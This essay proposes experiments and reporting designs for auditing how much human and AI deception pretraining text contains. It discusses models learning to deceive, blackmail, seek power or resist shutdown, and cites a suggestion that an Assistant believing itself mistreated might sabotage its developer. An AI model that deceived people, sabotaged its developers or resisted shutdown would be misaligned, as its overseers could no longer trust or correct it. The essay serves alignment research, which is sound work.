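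The hard part is keeping everything else the same. If researchers removed novels about swindlers, they would also reduce the amount of fiction, so they would have to replace each novel with a similar text without deception or power-seeking, such as a shipwreck story of the same length and period. They would have to do the same for history and business writing. They should also check that both sets of models predict ordinary text equally well, since a model might choose badly only because it understands less.

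This wouldn't take a huge number of models. Suppose again that the noise between training runs is 3 percentage points, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in the misalignment rate. The number of models they need for each corpus is about

7.85 × 2 × 3² / 5² ≈ 5.7,

so six of each, or 12 in total. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in under 12 hours on 16 processors. Twelve models of that size would take at most about 2,300 processor-hours.

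Models that small might not understand a liar's motives well enough to learn from them, so finding no effect could mean very little. As a check, the researchers could train a few more models with extra text about misbehaving AIs, since such text has changed models' answers in earlier experiments. If the extra AI text changed the misalignment rate and a tenfold increase in human deception didn't, the case for counting human text would be much weaker. If neither changed it, the models were probably too small for the test.

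The test questions should cover both AI dilemmas, such as whether to accept being shut down, and everyday conduct, such as whether to mislead a customer about a refund. Human text might affect only the everyday answers, and researchers who asked only about AI dilemmas would miss that effect.

### Changing the actor or the ending

Researchers could also take one set of stories and change who does the scheming. In one version, a regional manager lies to the board to keep a rival from getting a post. In another, the company's planning software tells the lie. In a third, nobody schemes. The plots would have to make sense for both a person and software, which rules out events such as a threat to unplug the schemer. The researchers would then train otherwise identical models, each with a different version added to its training text, and compare the results.

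If the stories about software changed how the Assistant behaved and the stories about managers didn't, that would support counting only text about AI. If the stories about managers had half the effect of the stories about software, leaving human text out would be hard to justify. Kutasov and colleagues came close to such a test with their advice about users' dilemmas, but they didn't compare a human and an AI facing the same dilemma.

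A small effect would be harder to interpret. In the invented corpus with 8% human deception and 0.05% text about misaligned AIs, there are 160 documents about human deception for every one about misaligned AIs. If the effects of documents add up, the human documents would have as much total influence as the AI documents even if each had only 1/160 of the effect. No affordable experiment could distinguish an effect that small from zero. If effects instead grow with the logarithm of the number of documents, the larger number of human documents matters much less. The experiment would therefore need several versions with different numbers of documents, to measure how quickly the effect levels off.

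The same stories could be given different endings, in which the manager either gets the post and enjoys it or is found out and dismissed by the board. Marks and colleagues point out that a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. They are discussing how developers reward models, but a story's context might matter in a similar way. If models lied more after stories in which lying succeeds, and less after stories in which it fails, an auditor could learn more from the ratio of the two kinds of story than from their total number. If both versions increased lying equally, the total would be more useful.

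A moralising narrator would spoil this comparison, because researchers couldn't tell whether the dismissal or the disapproval had caused any difference in results. They would need four versions, with and without disapproval for each ending.

Having a language model write all these stories could distort the answer. Vetter and colleagues say that, as far as they know, every demonstration of emergent misalignment has used machine-written examples or reinforcement learning, and none has used fine-tuning on human-written text. They suggest testing human-written instructions and replies to see whether the format or the machine's phrasing makes the difference. The actors and endings experiment should also include some stories by human writers. If only the machine-written stories had an effect, the experiment would provide little evidence about the effect of the novels in a real corpus.

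### Models from before AI

No model has been trained without text containing human deception, but several groups have trained models only on old text, which contains almost nothing about AI. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens with a cutoff of 1913. *Introducing talkie* presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a similar model trained on Polish text from before 1918. It explains that asking a modern model to imitate the period isn't good enough, because information about later events has to be suppressed in a modern model but is absent from one trained only on old text.

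These models are close to ideal for testing the dispute about human text, because their training text is full of schemers and embezzlers but contains no blog posts about AI takeover. If they deceive people when doing so helps them reach a goal, text about modern AI can't be necessary for such deception. If they are instead much more honest than modern models of equal ability, text about AI becomes a more likely cause of the modern models' deception.

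*Introducing talkie* suggests that models trained on different sources could help researchers understand personas and dispositions. But nobody seems to have published a test of whether any historical model lies, blackmails or seeks power. Luo and colleagues, for example, use their set of 2,344 historical events to test what the model knows and whether it keeps to its cutoff.

Researchers would have to adapt the usual tests for a model that has never heard of AI. It can't say what an AI should do, but it can play a private secretary in 1912 who has learned that his employer plans to replace him and has found a compromising letter. The researchers should first tell the model to deceive someone, to make sure that it can. If it can't, its honesty in the other tests isn't evidence that it would choose to be honest.

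The version of the model they tested would also matter. A base model that continues a story about a secretary may turn him into a blackmailer because that makes a better story. A chat version has more of a character of its own, but modern influence can get in during post-training. According to *talkie-1930-13b-it*, the description of talkie's chat version, its developers drew the first training examples from old etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides, but used a language model to judge its answers. If that judge was a modern model, it could have taught talkie how a modern assistant behaves. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid modern influence by limiting their model's training replies to words from historical documents.

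The old text may not be perfectly clean either. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey* reports that talkie has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Stories about dangerous artificial beings also predate computers. *Frankenstein* dates from 1818, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1920, the robots wipe out nearly all of humanity. Using a cutoff of 1913 instead of 1931 excludes *R.U.R.*

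Finally, a historical corpus differs from a modern one in almost every way. If talkie turned out to be unusually honest, the etiquette manuals in its corpus might be the reason. Finding that a historical model deceives would therefore be more informative than finding that it doesn't, but it still wouldn't show that the *amount* of human deception in its text matters.

### Comparing influence

Researchers could also make the missing comparison between the total influence of text about human deception and that of text about misaligned AIs, without training new models from scratch. They would randomly sample passages of each kind, estimate how much each passage contributed to a deceptive reply, and multiply the average for each kind by the number of such passages in the corpus.

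This gives weaker evidence than retraining would, but researchers could check the method on the small models above. If it correctly predicted which corpus would produce more deception, they would have some reason to trust it on models too expensive to retrain.

### What each side should expect

Some people think human text affects how inclined models are to deceive, others think only text about AI does, and others think post-training largely determines this.

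| Experiment | If human text matters | If only AI text matters | If post-training decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| More human deception, same AI text | The misalignment rate changes, perhaps in opposite directions before and after post-training | No change | A change before post-training, little afterwards |
| Same stories, human or AI actor | Both versions have an effect | Only the AI version does | Any effect mostly disappears after post-training |
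| Same human acts, rewarded or punished | More deception after at least one version | No effect from either | Any effect mostly disappears after post-training |
| Models from before AI | They sometimes deceive without instructions to | They rarely do | It depends on how developers trained the chat version |
| Total influence of each kind of text | Human text has a large share | AI text has nearly all of it | The totals say little about the finished assistant |

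The positions can all be partly right, since each kind of text might matter in different situations and post-training might override both wherever it applies. Before testing, researchers should write down what size of effect would support each position. Otherwise, a supporter of counting human text could treat any tiny difference as confirmation, and an opponent could dismiss a large one because the models were small.

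### Predicting behaviour by reading the data

An audit that could predict how a model will behave would be useful even without a full explanation. Such predictions are sometimes possible for fine-tuning data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which bad behaviours would appear in a model after training on a given dataset. They used 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. A failure counted as appearing if training made a model choose it significantly more often in multiple-choice questions, and if the increase was larger than the one caused by harmless training.

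Simply asking a strong model to read some of the data and forecast whether the failure would appear worked badly. A forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case in which the failure appeared than to one in which it didn't. Guessing would score 50%, and the 17 leading models tested scored between 48% and 65%.

Their own system scored 80%. It first has a language model inspect the dataset and write a report on any bad patterns. A second step rates how coherently the data pushes towards each failure. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared after other training runs and how often the model chose the bad option before training. The researchers tested the system on new datasets and on models stronger than those it was trained on.

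The formula relied almost entirely on the dataset's highest rating for *any* failure, which correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that later appeared. So the best predictor of deception was how strongly the data pointed to some kind of bad character, rather than how much of it was about deception. If the same is true of pretraining, an auditor might learn more by rating what a text implies about its speaker than by counting lies.

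Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide which examples to remove from ordinary chat data. Models trained on the remaining data usually behaved better on multiple-choice questions than models trained on the full data, but the benefit was unclear in longer simulated conversations. Forecasts of how a model answers test questions may therefore not predict how it behaves in use.

The researchers tested only fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples. Pretraining, which they left to future work, would be a much harder case. Every reply in their datasets came from the same character, the assistant, whereas a pretraining corpus contains millions of people who behave in contradictory ways. Their language model could also read between a tenth and a fifth of each dataset. It could not read that share of a trillion-token corpus, though a random sample might be enough.

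The lack of contrast would be a problem here too. Some of their datasets were harmless, and in others they had replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of ordinary chat data with bad examples. A forecaster can learn much more from those differences than from the difference between corpora with human shares of 7% and 9%. Their system's accuracy stopped improving after about 1,000 cases. Each trained model provides up to 16 cases, one for each kind of failure, so a similar study of pretraining might need at least 63 models. At $35,000 each, the models would cost about $2.2 million, and the researchers would still have to build corpora that differ far more than ordinary ones do.

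## How could an audit report human text?

An auditor who has labelled a sample of documents still has to choose which number to publish. At least five choices are reasonable, but none is an established standard, so most of what follows is argument about design. The closest published proposal seems to be the essay *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, which recommends labelling pretraining text sentence by sentence for deceit, power-seeking, criminality and psychopathy. The labels are meant for controlling what a model writes, but an auditor with access to them could also count them.

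In the invented corpus described earlier, 0.05% of documents show misaligned AIs, 8% show people deceiving each other, and none show both. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume every document is short and shows at most one incident. The auditor samples 100,000 documents, of which 50 show misaligned AIs and 8,000 show human deception.

| Design | What the auditor publishes | Decision it could inform |
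|---|---|---|
| Leave human text out | 0.05% | Whether to remove or add text about AI |
| Pool the two kinds | 8.05% | How much text a filter for both would remove |
| Report them separately | 0.05% and 8% | How corpora differ, and whether removing human text is feasible |
| Weight human text by similarity to an AI assistant's situation | 0.05% and, with one set of weights, 2.1% | Which human text to test first |
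| Report how often people who could gain by deceiving do so | 0.05% and 80% | Whether to add text about honest people |

The 2.1% and the 80% depend on further invented details, which come below.

### Leaving human text out, or pooling it

An audit takes the least work if it leaves human text out. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist of 685 terms in nine categories, including 32 names of fictional rogue AIs and 172 verbs such as "manipulates". A program can search a whole corpus for such terms without a language model, and people then need to read only what it flags. For the invented corpus, the auditor would report 0.05%, with a 95% interval from about 0.036% to 0.064%.

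An audit that counts only AI text is enough for a developer who is deciding what to do about AI stories. But if the developer replaced a tenth of its web pages with crime novels that never mention a computer, the audit would show no increase in bad text. If the next model lied more, readers of the audit would have no reason to suspect the novels. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* claims that language models "demonstrably learn deceit from humans". Even if that is true only of their ability to deceive, an auditor who counts only AI text shouldn't call the result "the share of deceptive text".

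Pooling requires labels for both human and AI text, then discards the distinction between them. Its main problem, as described earlier, is that small changes in human text can hide large changes in AI text. A pooled figure shows how much text a filter for both kinds would remove, but a developer can also get that total by adding two separate figures, which can't be recovered from the total alone.

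### Reporting human text separately

If the auditor labels all 100,000 documents for human deception, the estimate is 8%, with an interval from about 7.8% to 8.2%. Few decisions need that much precision, so the auditor could label every document for misaligned AIs but only a random 2,800 for human deception. The interval reflects only sampling error, so the auditor should also publish an estimate for each reading of the codebook.

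Labelling an entire corpus would cost far more, but *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* estimates that running GPT-4 once over a training set would already cost less than training a model like GPT-4 on it. It suggests saving money by using a cheap classifier to find nearly all the candidates and an expensive one to remove the false positives. An auditor who only wants a percentage doesn't need labels for the whole corpus, as a developer who wants to change it would.

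A separate figure for human text lets researchers compare corpora and judge whether removing that text in an experiment would be practical. But it counts every document equally, so a document about a surprise party adds as much to the 8% as one about Iago.

The essay proposes responding to a high figure by tagging the bad text instead of removing it, so that the model learns which sentences are deceitful. Developers would then prevent the finished model from producing the tag for deceit. The method comes from *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, which tested it on three simpler kinds of bad behaviour. According to the essay, tagging worked better there than filtering, which tended to make the models less capable. It is uncertain whether tagging would work for something as hard to label as deceit.

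### Weighting by similarity

If the Assistant takes after characters in situations like its own, a bookkeeper who misleads her employer might matter more than a general who misleads the enemy. An auditor could give each document a weight between 0 and 1 for how closely the deceiver's situation resembles an AI assistant's. With three groups of documents, the weighted share is

*W* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃,

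where each *p* is a group's share of the corpus and each *w* is its weight.

Suppose the 8% consists of 1% in which people deceive their superiors, 1% in which professionals deceive clients, and 6% in which anyone else deceives anyone else. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 give *W* = 1 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.1%. This requires little extra labelling, since coders only have to record who deceives whom in the documents they have already marked as deceptive.

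The difficulty is that nobody knows the right weights, and they can decide the result. Here are the invented corpus (A) and two others with the same total:

| | Corpus A | Corpus B | Corpus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People deceiving their superiors | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Professionals deceiving clients | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| All other human deception | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| **Total** | **8%** | **8%** | **8%** |
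| Weighted share, weights 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 2.1% | **3.0%** | 2.9% |
| Weighted share, weights 0.5, 1, 0.1 | 2.1% | 2.5% | **3.9%** |
| Weighted share, weights 0.2, 0.2, 1 | **6.4%** | 5.6% | 4.8% |

Each set of weights puts a different corpus at the top, and each can be defended. Someone who thinks of the developer as the Assistant's employer would choose the first, and someone who thinks of users as its clients would choose the second. One could also argue for the third, even though it gives the most weight to the people least like an assistant. Lu and colleagues found that models very rarely gave harmful answers while their activations were near the Assistant's end of the axis, so the characters to worry about may be the distant ones, which a model might take on after it has drifted.

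Other weights between 0 and 1 produce the remaining three orders, so an auditor can get any of the six possible rankings by choosing the weights. An auditor who already knows which corpus produced the most deceptive model could easily find weights that "predict" it, perhaps without intending to cheat. Auditors should therefore publish their weights before anyone tests the models.

Auditors should also check how much the ranking depends on the weights. One way is to repeatedly draw all three weights at random between 0 and 1. Corpus A then comes first in a third of the draws, corpus B in a quarter and corpus C in the rest, so the ranking mostly reflects the weights. If the auditor assumes only that deceiving a superior deserves more weight than deceiving a client, and that both deserve more than everything else, corpus A always comes last, while B and C each come first half the time. An auditor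 could reasonably report that A has the least of the worrying kind of text, but not that B is worse than C.

Researchers might instead measure similarity inside a model, as Lu and colleagues did for their 275 roles. The roles lined up similarly along the main direction in all three models they studied, with correlations above 0.92 between each pair. The models differed much more on finer distinctions. For the third most important direction, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was only 0.56, and Gemma's direction had almost nothing in common with either.

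These measurements are also of roles, but an auditor needs to weight situations. A consultant who lies to a client has the same role as one who tells the client an unwelcome truth. Even measuring closeness wouldn't settle whether closer characters should get more weight or less.

The weights could also be fitted to the outcomes of earlier training runs, as Chen and colleagues did for their forecasting formula. They also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the formula's four inputs and asked it to make the forecasts. It ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, scoring 78.5% compared with 80.1%. But its probabilities were much less accurate, with an average squared error of 0.206 compared with 0.134. So even a strong model may be a poor substitute for fitted weights when someone needs a probability.

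Fitting weights for pretraining would require many models trained on different corpora. Until those models exist, weights are guesses, and they are probably most useful for choosing which kind of human text to vary first in an experiment.

### How often the tempted give in

In a story where a clerk discovers that nobody checks the till, a language model has to predict whether he steals. For that prediction, the total number of thefts in the corpus matters less than how often clerks in his position steal. This suggests reporting a conditional rate:

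conditional rate = (documents in which someone could gain by deceiving and does) / (documents in which someone could gain by deceiving).

A model's misalignment rate is the same kind of ratio. A second version of the conditional rate counts only people who deceive and are rewarded for it.

Two corpora with the same 8% can differ greatly on both. Suppose, in this example, that everyone who deceives stood to gain:

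| Per 100,000 documents | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could gain by deceiving | 10,000 | 32,000 |
| They deceive | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| They deceive and are rewarded | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| **Conditional rate** | **80%** | **25%** |
| Deceive and are rewarded, as a share of all who could gain | 60% | 6% |

In corpus A, a person with something to gain usually lies and usually gets away with it. In corpus B, most people in that position are honest, and most liars do badly. A separate count of human deception would be the same for both.

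The auditor doesn't need an enormous sample to estimate the rate. Estimating corpus A's 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 documents in which someone could gain by deceiving, which means reading about 2,500 in all. The reading takes the most effort, because coders have to notice temptations that nobody gives in to, and a text may not draw attention to those.

The design can fail because the rate depends on which documents coders count. A shopkeeper could gain by giving the wrong change in almost any sale. If coders included another 40,000 documents in which someone merely had an opportunity to cheat, corpus A's rate would fall from 80% to 16%, even though the text was the same. A stricter rule would count only documents that make the temptation clear, for instance because the character considers lying or someone else points out what he could gain. That rule would miss people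 who are so honest that lying never occurs to them.

The conditional rate is most useful to a developer who is thinking of adding text. To bring corpus A's rate down to 50%, the developer could add 6,000 documents about people who resist temptation for every 100,000 documents already there. The developer could also remove 6,000 of every 8,000 documents that show deception, but that would discard a lot of good fiction.

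In experiments on AI text, adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones, which gives some reason to prefer adding. Tice and colleagues also tried both together. Among models trained on extra documents about well-behaved AIs, filtering the rest of the corpus reduced the misalignment rate on the article questions from 9.2% to 4.2% before post-training, but most of the advantage disappeared afterwards. No one has shown that these results hold for text about people, or that a corpus's conditional rate predicts anything about a model trained on it. A developer could also improve the rate by adding thousands of stories about honest clerks, even if the stories had no effect on the model.

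### Spies, courtiers and embezzlers

An auditor could also single out people who hide their aims from a supervisor, because their position resembles that of an AI assistant, whose developers can correct or replace it. This group would include an embezzling bookkeeper but not a jealous husband. In corpus A, people deceive their superiors in 1% of documents. That is 20 documents for every one about a misaligned AI, compared with 160 for human deception as a whole.

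The members of the group resemble an AI in different ways. An embezzler falsifies the records his employer relies on for his own benefit. A courtier who hides his ambition by telling the king what he wants to hear is closer to a sycophantic chatbot. A spy in a ministry deceives one authority out of loyalty to another, so he may be a better parallel for a model that follows an outsider's secret instructions than for one with its own aims.

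Marks and colleagues suggest that if the Assistant believed people had mistreated it, for example by making it do menial work it never agreed to, the model might portray it as resentful and willing to sabotage its developer. Stories about servants who take revenge on harsh masters resemble this case more than stories about spies do. The auditor should therefore record why subordinates hide their aims and whom they serve, because a single count would combine several different dangers.

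The group's conditional rate could differ a lot from the whole corpus's. Suppose that people tempted to deceive their superiors appear in 2,500 of corpus A's documents, and in 1,000 of those they deceive them. The rate is then 40% for this group and 93% for everyone else, a difference that the overall rate of 80% doesn't show. Because the group is rare, estimating its rate to within 5 points would take about 15,000 documents, six times as many as for the whole corpus.

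A more serious problem is that the auditor chose the group because of the theory that the audit is supposed to help test. If models behave like characters in similar situations, disloyal subordinates should matter most. If corpora with more disloyal subordinates did produce more deceptive models, that would fit the theory, but those corpora probably also contain more office life, crime reporting and spy novels, any of which could be the cause.

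An audit would benefit from comparing staff who deceive their managers with managers who deceive their staff. Both appear in the same novels and court reports, and only the direction of authority is different. If both groups predict a model's behaviour equally well, being supervised isn't what matters. The auditor could also include husbands and wives who deceive each other, and state in advance that this group should predict the model's behaviour less well.

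Measurements inside models don't clearly single out disloyal subordinates either. In Qwen 3 32B, Lu and colleagues found spies and saboteurs at one end of a direction, along with hackers, smugglers and robots, and caregivers and counsellors at the other end. They tentatively describe this direction as running from empathetic to blunt, which has little to do with betraying a superior. In the other two models, spies were not among the most extreme roles on the corresponding direction.

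### Counting people who stay honest

The conditional rate requires auditors to find people who could have deceived and didn't. Auditors have reason to report those people even if they don't calculate the rate, because a corpus that contains many liars may also contain many people who tell the truth even when it harms them, and a model learns to predict both.

*How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* recommends labelling good conduct as well as bad, so that a model can learn when people act in others' interests and when they stop. Its example is an employee who spends the working day serving the interests of the company and its owners. Apart from the salary, this looks like the conduct people want from an AI, but the essay argues that people rarely keep behaving this way towards total strangers when their own lives are at risk. A clerk who hands in a lost umbrella may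 teach a model little about resisting a large temptation, so an auditor could record how much each person gave up by being honest.

Naturally occurring examples of AI characters behaving well seem to be scarce. When Tice and colleagues collected documents to check their blocklist, they described those showing well-aligned AIs as rare. Their synthetic documents often had an AI consider a harmful option and then reject it. They suggest that this helped, and that the model trained on filtered text did less well because its training text had hardly any examples of an AI facing such a decision. Human text is full of such decisions. It is uncertain whether a model would apply them to itself, but an auditor who counted only the people who lie would not learn how many of these examples the text contains.

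Coders would need a rule for people who withhold information without lying. Marks and colleagues discuss how to train an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. Training it to say it doesn't know them teaches it to lie, and they predict that this will make the model more willing to lie elsewhere. Training it to say it can't reveal them lets it keep the secret honestly. By the same reasoning, a lawyer who openly refuses to discuss a client should count as honest, but one who falsely claims never to have met the client shouldn't.

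Motives are harder to record. A treasurer who refrains from stealing because the accounts are inspected every Friday is a poor example for an AI system that might one day operate without inspection. But a text may not give his reasons, and coders who guessed at them would probably disagree with each other. It would be safer to record whether he thinks he would be caught stealing, and to report honest conduct under observation separately from honest conduct that nobody is likely to check.

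Even text with many honest people in it would lack some of the traits developers want in an AI. Marks and colleagues mention several that are uncommon in fiction, including comfort with being switched off or modified, the ability to cooperate with many copies of oneself, and ease about having no lasting memory. An auditor could find thousands of loyal servants and honest treasurers in the text without finding one who had to decide whether to let an employer change his character.
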